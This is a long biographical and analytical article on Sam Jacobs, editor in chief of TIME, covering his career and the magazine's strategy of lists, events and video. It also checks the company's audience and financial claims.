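# Sam Jacobs: career and editorial priorities at TIME

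## Education, political reporting and the rise through TIME, 2004 to 2023

Sam Jacobs is an American journalist and the editor in chief of the news magazine TIME. The editor in chief heads the newsroom and is responsible for TIME's journalism on every platform, while a chief executive runs the business. Jacobs joined TIME in June 2013 as an editor on its website and became editor in chief in April 2023, at 37, as Maher reported in *Time appoints deputy editor Sam Jacobs as new editor-in-chief* (2023).

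Luce and Hadden conceived TIME as a digest of the week for busy people. In *Sam Jacobs, Editor-in-Chief, TIME, To Samir “Mr. Magazine™” Husni* (Husni, 2025), Jacobs says that New York had four hundred newspapers and "a couple of 20-year-olds" thought of putting it all into one smart package. TIME came out weekly until March 2020 and has appeared every other week since. Time Inc., the company Luce built around the magazine, published it for most of a century and became part of the conglomerate Time Warner in 1990. That stability ended soon after Jacobs arrived, and TIME had four owners between his first day and the end of 2018.

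Much of the public evidence about his rise consists of staff memos by the people who promoted him. These memos are good evidence of who had which duties and when, but they are less reliable on how well anyone performed, because promotion announcements rarely mention failures.

### School and Harvard

Jacobs graduated from Roxbury Latin, a boys' school in Boston, in 2004, according to the school's *Sam Jacobs ‘04 Named Editor in Chief of TIME*. He then studied history at Harvard and graduated in 2009, according to the Harvard History Department's *Samuel Jacobs '09*. That was five years after he finished school, and a degree usually takes four, but the department does not say when he enrolled.

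He concentrated on modern American thought. In a short account for the department, he praised it for encouraging "dilettantism" and admitted that studying William James was not the most obvious preparation for covering Rick Santorum, the Republican presidential candidate. He wrote that the degree taught him to "write clearly and think quickly".

Jacobs wrote his senior thesis on Walter Weyl, an economist and Progressive writer who helped found the political magazine *The New Republic* in 1914. The thesis was titled "Walter Weyl and the Progressive Mind", and its subtitle borrowed the name of Weyl's best-known book, *The New Democracy*. Jacobs worked from letters that hardly anyone had opened in fifty years. He has admitted that the thesis did not make Weyl any better known.

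As an undergraduate, Jacobs was associate managing editor of *The Harvard Crimson*, the student daily, and in January 2009 he published an interview with the law professor Lawrence Lessig in *The Boston Globe*.

### The Daily Beast, Newsweek and Reuters

In a note TIME published in April 2023, when he became editor in chief, Jacobs thanked his predecessor, Edward Felsenthal, who he said "gave me my first job in journalism". Jacobs did not name the employer, but it was almost certainly The Daily Beast, the news and opinion site that the editor Tina Brown launched in 2008.

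Felsenthal had spent fifteen years at *The Wall Street Journal*, where he covered the Supreme Court, founded the Personal Journal section and rose to deputy managing editor. He then became founding executive editor of The Daily Beast, where his job was to build the newsroom, according to the World Economic Forum's *Edward Felsenthal*. Jacobs graduated in 2009, and The Daily Beast's author page *Samuel P. Jacobs* includes a *Mad Men* reading list he wrote that August. Ten years later Felsenthal wrote that the two had worked together nearly every day for "most of the past decade". Of the employers on Jacobs's published résumé, only The Daily Beast fits those dates, though neither man names it in his statement.

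The Daily Beast and *Newsweek* merged over the winter of 2010–11. Jacobs was a staff reporter at the site and an associate editor at the magazine, where he worked on NewsBeast, the front section of short items. By 2011 he was writing about politics, usually by focusing on a person. He wrote about Michele Bachmann's 28-year-old son, who was advising her as she weighed a run for president. He interviewed Ken Mehlman, a former Republican Party leader, about raising money and votes for same-sex marriage in New York. Another piece traced a quarrel between Rick Perry and Mitt Romney to Perry's devotion to the Boy Scouts.

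The most widely circulated article was Jacobs's *Elizabeth Warren* (2011), a profile of the Harvard law professor, who was then running for the Senate in Massachusetts. Jacobs argued mainly that conservatives had misread her as a Marxist. He reported that she had been a registered Republican into her forties, had entered politics only in 1995 through a committee on bankruptcy law, and would not tell him whether she had voted for Ronald Reagan. "Warren's no lefty," he wrote. He also cited her research on family debt, which a writer in the conservative *Weekly Standard* had compared approvingly to Richard Nixon's politics.

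Hardly anyone discussed that argument. The profile opened by quoting Warren on Occupy Wall Street, the protest movement then camped in American cities: "I created much of the intellectual foundation for what they do." The headline shortened this to "I Created Occupy Wall Street", in quotation marks, although the article does not quote her as saying that and it is a much bigger boast. Reporters often do not write their own headlines, and who wrote this one is unknown. By 26 October the story had crossed the Atlantic, where *Elizabeth Warren takes credit for Occupy Wall Street’s ideology* (Shackle, 2011) described the criticism from the right. When reporters in Framingham asked Warren about the remark, she played it down but stood by the protesters' message, according to Mother Jones' *AUDIO* (2011).

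Jacobs then published the exchange. His follow-up, a second *Elizabeth Warren* article (2011), places the interview in Quincy on 12 October, three days before Warren first visited the Boston protest. He had asked why she was keeping her distance from the movement, and whether showing solidarity would get in the way of her campaign. She replied that she wanted to put it "in a way that doesn't sound puffy", then said the sentence about the intellectual foundation. The profile had quoted her accurately but left out both the question and her worry about how the answer would sound. The follow-up also reported that a Republican spokesman responded by tying Warren to the arrest of at least 141 protesters in Boston. Warren won the seat a year later.

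Late in 2011 Jacobs moved to the news agency Reuters to cover the presidential campaign. The Daily Beast calls him a campaign correspondent, while TIME's *Sam Jacobs*, his official biography, gives his title as national political correspondent. This is the least documented part of his reporting career. The fullest description of the work is his own brief one for Harvard, which mentions no specific stories and no candidate except Santorum.

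### An editor for Time.com

TIME hired Jacobs away in the summer of 2013. Felsenthal, who had joined TIME that year to run its digital side, announced the appointment with Rick Stengel, then the magazine's editor. Jacobs was to start on 17 June as a senior editor of Time.com, according to Adweek's *Sam Jacobs Joins Time.com as Senior Editor*.

Their memo to staff announced "two exciting developments". The first was that Time.com had set a traffic record for the second month running, and the second was Jacobs's arrival. The order suggests that TIME wanted more readers for its website, and Felsenthal was building a round-the-clock news and video desk to get them. A political reporter from a wire service, where speed is most of the job, suited that plan, though the opening of the memo gives no targets or duties for Jacobs himself. The site's audience was already breaking records before he started,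 so the growth celebrated in later memos did not begin with him.

In 2014 TIME promoted Jacobs to assistant managing editor. Adweek's *Time Promotes Four* lists him beside Matt Vella, a business and technology editor who received the same promotion. It gives Jacobs's old and new titles but does not describe his responsibilities, which are harder to establish for this post than for any other he held at TIME. Time Warner had already spun off its magazines in June 2014, making Time Inc. an independent business that depended on publishing for its revenue as print advertising was shrinking.

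Time Inc. responded by pooling its titles. In July 2016, its chief content officer, Alan Murray, sorted them into four groups, each under an editorial director charged with finding new audiences and efficiencies across titles (Poynter, 2016). Nancy Gibbs, who had followed Stengel as TIME's editor, took the news group. Felsenthal moved up to oversee a dozen of the company's news and lifestyle websites. In mid-September, Time Inc. also replaced its chief executive with Rich Battista, a former Fox executive, to speed the move from print to digital, according to *Time Inc. CEO Joe Ripp Steps Down As New Chief Promises Growth* (Ingram, 2016). About two weeks later, TIME made Jacobs executive editor for digital. The sequence suggests an ordinary chain of promotion, in which Felsenthal left for a bigger job and Jacobs, who had worked with him for years, took on more of TIME's own site.

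### Running the newsroom through two sales

Felsenthal succeeded Gibbs as editor of TIME in September 2017, and within weeks he rearranged the senior staff. The memo, which TIME published that October, gave Jacobs the day-to-day operation of the newsroom across all platforms. It also contained a more concrete instruction:

> all story proposals and reporting assignments will now go through Sam.

Felsenthal's stated reason was that reporters should plan for digital readers as well as print readers from the start. The editor in charge of the website now controlled what everyone else worked on, which was a real transfer of power at a magazine with a weekly print deadline. That control had limits, since Siobhan O'Connor ran the magazine from day to day, Kelly Conniff became editor of Time.com, and deputy editor Eben Shapiro oversaw budgets, staffing and standards.

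Felsenthal credited Jacobs's judgment with guiding Time.com to "repeated audience records over the past year". The larger figures Felsenthal gave were for the whole staff's work: a reach of 100 million people across all platforms, nearly 40 per cent of them aged 18 to 34, and a billion video streams that year. A second memo, which TIME (2017) published in December, gave an average of more than 53 million monthly readers, up more than 15 per cent on 2016. The two totals evidently count different things. The second memo credits many people for the results, including the manager of TIME's Instagram account and the editor of a data team whose stories drew heavy traffic. It does not list Jacobs, but it dealt with other people's promotions.

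Meredith, the Iowa publisher of *Better Homes & Gardens*, bought TIME's owner, Time Inc., in January 2018 for about $2.8 billion including debt. It had little use for a news magazine and soon put TIME up for sale. Felsenthal led the search for a buyer, and in September 2018 Meredith agreed to sell TIME to Marc and Lynne Benioff for $190 million in cash, roughly seven per cent of what it had paid for Time Inc. Lynne Benioff is a philanthropist, and her husband, Marc, co-founded the business software company Salesforce, which had no part in the deal.

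The new owners kept Felsenthal as editor in chief and also made him chief executive. In April 2019, days after TIME finished separating its systems from Meredith's, Felsenthal cited his own "increased responsibilities" and named Jacobs deputy editor. Jacobs would "oversee our journalism across all platforms and manage the newsroom", Felsenthal wrote in the memo that TIME (2019) published. Under the 2017 instruction, Jacobs had already been running the newsroom's daily work for eighteen months, so the promotion was a smaller step than the title implies.

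Jacobs still shared the rank of deputy editor with Shapiro, who was responsible for launching new coverage in health, business and technology. MediaPost's *'Time' Names Team of New Top Editors* also reported this division of labour. Ben Goldberger continued to oversee the magazine and Person of the Year, TIME's annual choice of whoever most shaped the news. Dan Macsai oversaw TIME100, the yearly list of the people TIME judges most influential.

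Felsenthal praised Jacobs most warmly in the 2019 memo, writing that he had hired dozens of journalists, overseen record growth in the global audience and played "a major role" in joining the print and digital staffs. The hiring claim is the most useful of these, because recruiting is something an individual editor does. Felsenthal added that potential buyers had repeatedly remarked on how well Jacobs explained TIME's editorial vision. As his boss, Felsenthal may have been generous, but Jacobs was among the people who presented TIME to bidders, so he had a small part in the sale.

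By May 2021 Jacobs had moved a level above the website he was hired to work on and was signing newsroom reorganisations jointly with Felsenthal. *Time announces changes to its editorial structure* (Ahmed, 2021) reproduces their note, which sets three goals: more subscriptions, digital transformation and a stronger culture. The note also put Conniff in charge of the magazine and the team of editors who run TIME's main platforms.

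The main source for the rest of Jacobs's time as deputy is Jessica Sibley, who had become chief executive by the time Felsenthal stepped down as editor in March 2023. In the note TIME published then, naming Jacobs interim editor in chief, she said he had expanded live events, created and launched a product called The Leadership Brief, built a sustainability section for TIME's climate venture, TIME CO2, and tied the newsroom more closely to the company's film and television arm, TIME Studios. Four weeks later, when she announced his permanent appointment, she described much of the same work more loosely, as part of a newsroom integration in which he had "played a major role". She did not list The Leadership Brief, the only item she had plainly called his creation.

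## The 2023 appointment as editor in chief

Jacobs took over only the editorial part of the job his predecessor, Edward Felsenthal, had once held. Felsenthal was both editor in chief and chief executive from 2018 until November 2022, when TIME split the roles. Jessica Sibley, the chief operating officer of Forbes, became chief executive on November 21. Roush (2022), in *Forbes COO Sibley to become Time CEO*, quotes *The Wall Street Journal*'s report that she was taking over business operations. Felsenthal stayed on as editor and added the title of executive chairman. In a note that TIME published, he told staff he was "thrilled to return" his "primary focus to our content". He gave up the editorship four months later.

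### Four weeks as interim editor

On Monday 27 March 2023 Sibley told staff that Felsenthal had decided to step down and that Jacobs was interim editor in chief from that day. TIME's *Sam Jacobs is Named Interim Editor in Chief* reproduces her note and Felsenthal's. Felsenthal wrote that leaders have to recognise "the right time to make a change". TIME had turned 100 earlier that month and he had been there for ten years; he gave no other reason.

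Felsenthal stayed involved with TIME. Sibley wrote that he would manage new projects, write, represent TIME, interview people on stage at its events and produce specials with TIME Studios. None of these duties gave him control of the newsroom. He had been executive chairman since November, and on 1 June he left the staff and became a contributing editor. Press reports got these dates slightly wrong. Tobitt (2023), in *Time editor-in-chief Edward Felsenthal steps down*, gives 1 June as the date he became executive chairman, and Maher dates his return to the company to that month. TIME's masthead still lists him as executive chairman, alongside Sibley and Jacobs.

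Sibley did not say in March how long the interim arrangement would last or whether she was considering anyone else. On 24 April, four weeks later, she made Jacobs's appointment permanent, effective immediately.

If TIME considered other candidates, their names did not become public. Maher, TheWrap's *Time Names Sam Jacobs Editor-in-Chief* and MediaPost's *Sam Jacobs Named EIC At Time* all covered the appointment without mentioning a rival or a search. This is weak evidence that there were no other candidates, because the reports were short and relied largely on the company's announcement, and outsiders do not always learn of private approaches.

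TIME has run a much more open contest in the past. In 2006 John Huey, the editor in chief of the parent company, Time Inc., spent months talking to scores of journalists, advised by a former *New York Times* public editor, before he chose Rick Stengel. Newswatch's *Richard Stengel is chosen to be top editor at Time* (2006) names two of the people Huey met, Michael Kinsley and Jacob Weisberg, and describes two weeks of speculation that also included Tina Brown. The 2017 handover was much quicker. Nancy Gibbs stepped down on a Tuesday, and Felsenthal, her digital editor, had the job by that Thursday, according to Time Inc.'s announcement (2017).

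The 2023 succession looks more like the second of these. Jacobs had been deputy editor for four years, and four weeks is little time to recruit an outsider. The most likely explanation is that he was the favourite from the start and that the interim title gave Sibley, who had been at the company for only four months, time to make sure.

### Two notes to staff

Sibley and Jacobs each wrote to staff on 24 April, and TIME published the notes together. Sibley wrote that Jacobs would lead the global newsroom, guide its journalism and "drive innovation across editorial" while the company concentrated on digital transformation and larger audiences. She then listed his qualifications, many of which concerned businesses attached to the newsroom: live events, TIME Studios and TIME CO2, which had just held its first Earth Awards. She also credited him with guiding the strategy of a digital operation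 that had won Emmys and National Magazine Awards.

Sibley praised Jacobs's "vision" but did not describe it. She ended by looking forward to working with him on "our shared goals in TIME 3.0", her name for her plan for the company. She told the business school IMD that when Marc Benioff approached her about the chief executive's job, he asked how she would transform the company, and "TIME 3.0" was the first thing she wrote down. Jacobs was therefore joining a programme that the owner and the chief executive had already discussed.

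Jacobs wrote about journalism and did not mention events, TIME Studios, TIME CO2 or the audience figures. He promised to maintain readers' trust and to build a culture "where we challenge and support one another". He described integrity and innovation as part of what TIME's journalists had inherited and as "necessary ingredients of our future".

His one detailed example came from Yahidne, a Ukrainian village where Russian soldiers held residents captive in a basement for nearly a month in 2022. TIME worked with Ukrainian journalists to publish the villagers' photographs and their account of surviving. In April 2023 the residents saw themselves in the magazine, and Jacobs attached a photograph that, he wrote, showed the "vitality and reach" of TIME's journalism as well as anything he knew. Sibley used reach to mean 105 million people, while Jacobs illustrated it with a story about one village,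 and that story's value has little to do with traffic.

The contrast between the two notes is easy to overstate, since Sibley used the phrase "trusted journalism" three times and Jacobs mentioned innovation. Sibley, as chief executive, also had to justify the appointment, while Jacobs, as a new editor writing to reporters, had every reason to talk about reporting. Still, the notes together give a fair idea of the job. Sibley expected an editor who would help build events, films and new lines of business, and Jacobs told the staff that he would judge the work by whether readers could trust it. He did not say what he would do if those aims conflicted, and he announced no new coverage, hires or changes of format.

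Neither of them publicly named artificial intelligence as a priority in April, though Jacobs may already have had plans for it. ChatGPT was almost five months old by then, and TIME was already covering AI, including a story that spring on technology companies' lobbying against Europe's AI rules. That September, TIME published TIME100 AI, a list of 100 influential people in the field.

### The company's claims

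Sibley said that Jacobs was TIME's 19th top editor and the youngest to lead it since Henry Luce, and that TIME had the largest audience in its history.

Earlier counts are consistent with Jacobs being TIME's 19th top editor. Newswatch counts Stengel as the 16th managing editor, which was then the top editor's title. The Harvard Kennedy School, where Gibbs now teaches, calls her the 17th editor, and Time Inc. called Felsenthal the 18th. These counts probably all come from the company, though.

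The claim about age is shakier. Jacobs was 37 when he was appointed. Maher compares him with Luce, who he says was 25 when he co-founded the magazine in 1923. Luce was strictly 24, since he was born in April 1898 and the first issue came out in March. But the other founder, Briton Hadden, edited TIME in its early years. TheWrap instead uses 1929, when Luce became editor in chief of all Time Inc.'s publications at 31.

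Jacobs is older than Luce on either date. But John Shaw Billings became TIME's managing editor in 1933, according to his obituary in the magazine, *The Press*. Billings was born in 1898, so he was 34 or 35 when he took over, at least two years younger than Jacobs. He also seems to be one of the 19. The known managing editors from Hadden and Luce through Stengel total 16 only if he is included. Sibley's two claims are therefore hard to reconcile, because the count includes Billings but the age comparison leaves him out.

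Her claim may well be right if "since Luce" means since Luce gave up control, which would exclude Billings. Luce was still editor in chief of the whole company when Billings ran TIME, and he kept that post until 1964. He also held a separate title as the magazine's editor, which passed in 1949 to T. S. Matthews, who had been managing editor for six years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Thomas Stanley Matthews; Former Editor of Time Magazine*. Stengel and Felsenthal were both 51 when they were appointed, so Jacobs was young by recent standards. Axios' *Time to remove digital paywall* (2023) went further and called him the youngest editor in chief in TIME's history, which is wrong if Luce counts.

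The audience figure is the hardest to check. Sibley put it at 105 million people worldwide, 45 per cent of them (about 47 million) under 35. MediaPost describes this as a "combined" audience that includes more than 50 million social media followers and 1 million print subscribers. The remaining 54 million or so are presumably mostly website visitors.

So followers make up nearly half of the total. Following an account takes one click, and many followers may rarely see a TIME story. Subscription Insider puts the following at over 51 million across six platforms. A subscriber who reads the website and follows TIME on two of those platforms could be counted four times unless TIME removed the duplicates, and Sibley did not say whether it had.

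Judging by the 2017 figures, TIME's 2023 audience figure of 105 million may count some people more than once. Late in 2017, TIME reported an average of 53 million monthly readers, and Time Inc. had put TIME's social reach at more than 50 million. Those add up to almost exactly the "more than 100 million" that Time Inc. was then claiming as TIME's total reach. If TIME calculated the 2023 figure the same way, it counted accounts, visits and subscriptions, and the number of separate people is lower than 105 million. The number of young readers would also be lower than the reported 47 million.

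TIME claimed an audience of more than 100 million in September 2017, 100 million in November 2022 and more than 105 million in March 2023. The last figure was "the largest audience in our history" by TIME's own count, but the total had risen by only about 5 per cent in five and a half years, and the social following had hardly changed. The share of young readers apparently rose from nearly 40 per cent in 2017, though the two figures aren't directly comparable because the older one covered people aged 18 to 34, while "under 35" also includes people under 18.

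Print circulation, about 1.04 million in 2023, is the most reliable part of the 105 million total but only 1 per cent of it. The total also does not reflect Jacobs's work as editor in chief, since Sibley had used the same number four weeks earlier to praise Felsenthal.

### Owners, chief executive and editor

Marc and Lynne Benioff promised in 2018 to stay out of TIME's daily operations and journalistic decisions (Fortune, 2018). According to Rappler, the sale announcement left both to TIME's existing executives. Marc Benioff repeated in a CNN interview that he would stay out of journalistic decisions (*Marc Benioff*, 2018).

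The Benioffs have still been active owners. Both sat on TIME's board, and Felsenthal met Marc Benioff at least once a month outside board meetings, according to Axios' *How Marc Benioff is transforming Time magazine* (2022). Soon after the purchase, Benioff asked whether the TIME100 gala could become a summit. Felsenthal offered to do it the following year, but Benioff suggested trying at once, with two months to go, and TIME did. Felsenthal also said that the owners took no part in editorial decisions. He was in a position to know, but the Benioffs employed him. The summit, which had Hillary Clinton, Jared Kushner and Tim Cook on stage, was also partly business and partly journalism, so his statement did not settle who should make decisions about it.

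The owners' clearest power is over top appointments. Benioff recruited Sibley, who announced Jacobs's appointment. She did not say whether the owners had approved her choice, though Jacobs thanked her and then the Benioffs in his note.

That chain is shorter than the one at Time Inc. Under the 2016 reorganisation, all the company's US editors reported to Alan Murray, a journalist. Murray answered to one executive, Rich Battista, on business and editorial matters, and separately to the chief executive on editorial independence, according to the memo in Fortune (2016). An editor under commercial pressure could therefore turn to a senior journalist who had direct access to the chief executive. Battista and Murray announced Felsenthal's appointment together the next year, whereas Sibley announced Jacobs's alone and described no comparable safeguard. One may exist privately, but the only publicly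 known basis for the editor's independence is the owners' promise and his relationship with the chief executive.

In practice, Sibley's responsibility for the business overlaps with Jacobs's for the journalism. She oversees the magazine and the digital platforms, along with TIME Studios, events and TIME for Kids, according to her biography at the Milken Institute. Three days after Jacobs's appointment, she announced the end of the website's paywall and called it both a business and an editorial decision, one that mattered "to Sam and myself". When TIME later laid off 22 people, including some from the editorial team, she sent the memo, according to Digiday's *Amid layoffs and cost cutting*. In a 2025 progress report published by TIME, she listed recent interviews and promoted TIME Longevity, a "new editorial platform" on ageing. So Sibley controls the budget and speaks for the company even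 about coverage. How much say Jacobs had in the layoffs or the new platform is not public.

Jacobs speaks for TIME most clearly through its choice of stories. After the magazine named Donald Trump its Person of the Year for 2024, Jacobs called the choice "an obvious decision for those of us at TIME" on television. Mediaite's *Billionaire Owner of TIME Tells Trump ‘We Look Forward To Working Together’* reported that Benioff congratulated Trump on social media hours later and wrote of "working together". The post is not evidence that Benioff influenced the choice, and an owner can share his opinions without breaking his promise. But readers saw the owner courting the subject of the cover within a day of publication, which makes an editor's independence harder to show.

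Benioff can also sell TIME. That same month, he said there was "no deal on the table" and that he was proud to own the magazine because "fair and balanced journalism" was so important, according to Fortune's *Salesforce’s Benioff says ‘no deal’ to sell Time magazine* (2024). A new owner would not be bound by what the Benioffs promised in 2018.

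## Digital publishing, video, lists and live events

Under Jacobs, TIME earns much of its money by recognising people. A cover or a place on a TIME100 list brings prestige, and the people recognised then come to TIME's events. Sponsors pay to be associated with them, and video of the events reaches people who may never have bought the magazine. Jacobs calls the central recurring projects, such as Person of the Year, "franchises".

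### Covers, lists and events

Jacobs explained his reasoning most fully to Husni in June 2025, saying that people still covet the cover because print gives it authority and TIME produces a limited number each year. About 5 per cent of covers appear only online, usually when the news would be stale by the time a printed copy arrived.

Jacobs also said that TIME makes fewer covers than when he started. He may be right, since TIME was a weekly in 2013 and varied its covers by region, but covers are less scarce than he implies. In a November 2025 memo, Sibley (2025) counted more than 70 cover stories that year, which is nearly three per issue for a magazine that publishes about 26 issues a year.

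TIME's lists extend the prestige of its cover to many more people. Jacobs argues that the magazine was once a reader's main link to TIME, but many people no longer read a magazine every week, so TIME needs other ways to reach them. TIME also draws event guests from the lists. Jacobs said the number of events had grown from "about three or four" a year to nearly 35.

Jacobs gave no starting year, and his colleagues use other baselines. Sibley's memo lists 11 events in 2022 and 37 in 2025, but *Time CEO Jessica Sibley says B2B shift is working for 101-year-old brand* (Ponsford, 2024) quotes her as saying "from seven events to over 30". Growth was roughly tenfold by Jacobs's count and a little over threefold by the memo's. The recent totals are more consistent. *Why Publishers Are Getting Into the Live Events Business* (Katz, 2026) reports that TIME expected to hold 47 events in 2026.

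Most of the events are small. Sibley counted 5,400 attendees in 2025, or about 146 per event, so the events add almost nothing to TIME's audience. They matter because of who attends and which companies pay to be there. According to Sibley, 91 per cent of that year's event partners also spent money elsewhere at TIME. This is the best evidence that the parts of the strategy support one another, although some of those companies may have been advertisers before they became event partners.

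TIME put the rapper Megan Thee Stallion on TIME100 Next, its list of emerging leaders, in 2019 and on the main TIME100 list a year later. According to Ponsford, that relationship helped TIME Studios get access for a documentary about her life, which it sold to Amazon for "a very big number". The relationship began four years before Jacobs became editor in chief, so he inherited this model, which he then expanded.

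### Choosing Taylor Swift

TIME chooses its Person of the Year for influence, for good or ill. According to the editor's letter in TIME (2019), the formal process starts with a meeting in early autumn. Reporters then start work on the strongest candidates. Kelly Conniff ran the project from 2023 to 2025.

The idea of choosing Taylor Swift as Person of the Year came up in the summer of 2023. Jacobs told Husni that the first reaction was "we can't do that", because Swift was an entertainer and the title usually went to presidents or to people like Elon Musk. Husni's introduction misdates the choice to 2024, the year TIME picked Donald Trump.

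The staff debated the candidates in September, an annual argument that Jacobs (2023) called "both entertaining and contentious" in his letter to readers. Sam Lansky, a writer who had known Swift through his work for more than a decade, then visited her at home that autumn. Their conversation was her first in-depth one with a journalist in nearly four years.

In a podcast that TIME (2023) released after the 2023 Person of the Year announcement, Jacobs said the list of past winners reflected the biases of the people who had made it, himself included. He had kept Wikipedia's page on the list open all autumn. It included fourteen US presidents, five Russian or Soviet leaders and three popes. He argued that two wars and a dysfunctional US government had shown the limits of hard power that year. Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and Musk had won for changing daily life through their companies, and he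 thought culture could change it just as much.

TIME announced the choice on 6 December. Swift beat finalists including Vladimir Putin, King Charles III, Barbie and the striking Hollywood actors and writers, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023). She was the first person to win for success in the arts.

Jacobs based part of his case for Swift on her influence. In his announcement in TIME (2023), he noted that tens of thousands of people registered to vote after she encouraged them to, and that a US diplomat had told him how much it meant to have her perform in the diplomat's host country. But Jacobs also praised her for "bringing joy to a society desperately in need of it", which has nothing to do with the official criterion. On WNYC's *Taylor Swift's Influence* (2023), the host, Brian Lehrer, said one could argue for the head of Hamas on the same standard. Jacobs replied that TIME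 tried to apply it consistently, but he did not explain why Swift had been more influential.

A caller to the programme asked whether TIME simply wanted to sell copies to Swift's fans. Jacobs said he heard the criticism and pointed to TIME's recognition of people in AI, but he did not answer the question about sales. Husni later put the issue's newsstand sales at more than 200,000, compared with the usual 50,000 or 60,000. Jacobs agreed the issue had been "very successful", but said newsstands were now a small part of the business and that he also looked at press coverage and credibility.

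High sales do not prove that TIME chose Swift for the money. The interview raises a subtler problem. Swift rarely talks to reporters, so access to her was valuable in itself, and TIME had it before announcing the winner. It is not known whether she would have agreed to the interview without a good chance of the title.

By December many people thought the result was inevitable, and Poynter's *Does Time magazine still matter?* called her "the obvious choice". But Jacobs told WNYC on the day of the announcement that the choice was never a certainty, so his story of early doubts does not appear to be hindsight.

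Even this cover was hard to make money from online. Sibley told Ponsford that TIME had heard the interview was not "brand safe", a label that leads advertisers to avoid an article. That helps explain why TIME prefers to sell sponsors a whole project that includes print, web, social media and an event.

### Creators and video

In 2026 Jacobs pushed the newsroom further into online video. In *Creator-style content helps Time deliver seven-fold increase in Youtube views* (Tobitt, 2026), he said TIME now works with creators, people who post to their own social media audiences, "as if they were columnists". It also hires them much like freelancers, including one who made videos about soccer in New York during the World Cup. Jacobs said about half of the newsroom's traditional text editors and reporters had "contributed meaningfully" to social video that year.

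His most striking figure was a 773 per cent rise in YouTube views in the second quarter. That rise took views to about 8.7 times their earlier level, so the headline's "seven-fold" is too low. Tobitt does not give the starting number, so it is unclear how many views TIME gained.

According to the article, the red carpet livestream for the main TIME100 gala in April, co-hosted by the *Love Island* star Maura Higgins, had 50,000 YouTube views, and the one for July's sports gala had 9,000. These are small numbers for a company that claims an audience of more than 120 million.

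Sean Gregory, TIME's senior sports correspondent, filmed himself walking 13 miles from Manhattan to a World Cup stadium in New Jersey to avoid a $98 train fare. Jacobs said five million people watched, a hundred times the April livestream's total. The comparison is rough because his figure covers all of TIME's platforms, but it suggests that a good reporting idea can draw more viewers than a celebrity host.

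Jacobs's main editorial argument for video is that audiences trust an institution more when they can see the individuals inside it. TIME, which began without bylines, now puts its reporters on camera. He said creators must meet TIME's editorial standards, but called that "sort of the wrong posture" because TIME should also learn from the creators.

Jacobs compares creators to columnists, but an editor has less leverage over what creators do elsewhere. Columnists usually reach readers through the magazine, whereas creators arrive with an audience and perhaps sponsors. The broadcaster Piers Morgan is an extreme case. TIME Studios is making an interview series with him that will run on both their channels, and the two will share the revenue. Jacobs wants ten more shows on similar terms within two years.

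Jacobs is still hiring experienced reporters. On 16 November 2026, he and his executive editor, Alex Altman, told staff that Molly Ball would return from *The Wall Street Journal* in January as Washington bureau chief. Ball covered national politics for TIME from 2017 to 2023. According to the memo, reproduced in *WSJ's Ball returning to Time magazine* (Roush, 2026), she will write ambitious features, mentor reporters and help lead the expansion of video and audio.

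### The newer lists and their sponsors

TIME had eight of what Sibley calls "editorial tentpoles" in 2022 and eighteen by late 2025. The additions included Longevity, Philanthropy and Creators, although Tobitt calls the July 2026 Creators list the first. TIME Visionaries followed in June 2026. In September, TIME launched TIME100 Art with the painter Amy Sherald on the cover, according to Newsroom America.

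TIME could be accused of creating lists because sponsors want them. In June 2026 it announced Trailblazers, a "new editorial list, presented by Autodesk", which was due to appear three months later. The list recognises people in design, engineering and technology, and Autodesk sells design and engineering software. In March 2026, TIME and Commvault, which sells data protection, launched an award for the chief information security officer of the year, and people in that job are Commvault's potential customers.

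Jacobs answers that choosing people takes editorial skill. He told Husni that picking the 100 most influential people in health requires "historical knowledge, relationships, conversations", and that AI could not yet do it with TIME's "editorial spin". The main list does include people with no obvious commercial appeal. The labour organiser Dolores Huerta joined it in 2026 at 96, and editors and reporters around the world contributed to the selection, according to the abstract of *How We Chose the 2026 TIME100* (Jacobs, 2026).

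This is a good defence of how TIME picks the names, but it doesn't address who picks the lists' subjects. Even if TIME's editors chose every Trailblazer on merit, the list might still exist only because a design software company was willing to pay for it. The relationships Jacobs mentions inform the editors' choices, but they are also part of what TIME sells.

Jacobs is personally close to this conflict because, as editor in chief, he interviews people from the same group that TIME's sales staff are trying to sell to. In June 2026 TIME launched *The CEO Moment with Sam Jacobs*, a series of video interviews about business leadership. Sibley told Ponsford that TIME now sells directly to chief executives and heads of marketing at "the biggest brands with the biggest budgets".

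### The paywall, layoffs and finances

TIME removed its website's paywall on 1 June 2023, five weeks after Jacobs's appointment. It had about 250,000 digital subscribers that year, according to Press Gazette. In TIME's announcement, Sibley said that information should be available to as many people as possible, wherever they lived and whatever their means. Eighteen months later, she told Ponsford that selling to individual readers "wasn't a big enough business".

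In the first year, traffic stayed roughly flat, advertising revenue rose and TIME lost most of its digital subscribers, according to data from TIME and the measurement firm Comscore summarised by NewsLab. The flat traffic was disappointing if the aim was more readers, but it mattered less to TIME than it would to most publishers. By June 2025, less than 15 per cent of TIME's core revenue depended on web page visits, according to *TIME CEO Jessica Sibley Announces First-Half 2025 Progress and Shares Strategic Outlook* (Sibley, 2025).

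TIME cut its newsroom staff as its events grew. In January 2024 it laid off about 30 people across the company, including 15 per cent of its unionised editorial staff and most of the staff of TIME for Kids, according to KTVZ's *TIME Magazine lays off 15% of unionized editorial staff*. The next year Jacobs told Husni that TIME for Kids was a model for adapting journalism to a new audience.

Sibley announced the 22 layoffs by memo later in 2024. According to Editor & Publisher's *Time Magazine lays off 22 staffers amid advertising pullback, restructuring*, she blamed weaker advertising budgets and changes to search and social media algorithms, and said TIME would concentrate on faster-growing subjects such as climate, AI and health. TIME has a TIME100 list for each of those subjects. That year's climate forum was the most profitable event in TIME's history, according to MediaPost's *'Time'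 May Be Close To Having A Positive Cash Flow*. So commercial prospects influence what TIME covers as well as which lists it makes.

TIME's finances seem to have improved. Sibley reported that the TIME100 summit and gala made a profit for the first time in 2024. In June 2025 she wrote that the company's cash needs had improved by 83 per cent since 2022, but positive cash flow was still its "number-one business goal". By November TIME had been "self-funded" in four of the previous five quarters, and advertising revenue was up 22 per cent for the year. Her next year-end memo, *TIME Accelerates Revenue Growth, Business Diversification and Global Expansion in 2026* (Sibley, 2026), reports double-digit revenue growth and a record number of events.

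These are all the company's own claims, and some are hard to reconcile. Sibley told Ponsford that events made up 28 per cent of revenue in late 2024, but in her 2025 memo she wrote that events and digital together made up 28 per cent in 2023. MediaPost reported that events revenue grew by just over 15 per cent in 2024. If total revenue was flat, events alone would have made up about 24 per cent in 2023, leaving only 4 per cent for digital. That seems far too low, so the two figures are probably shares of different totals.

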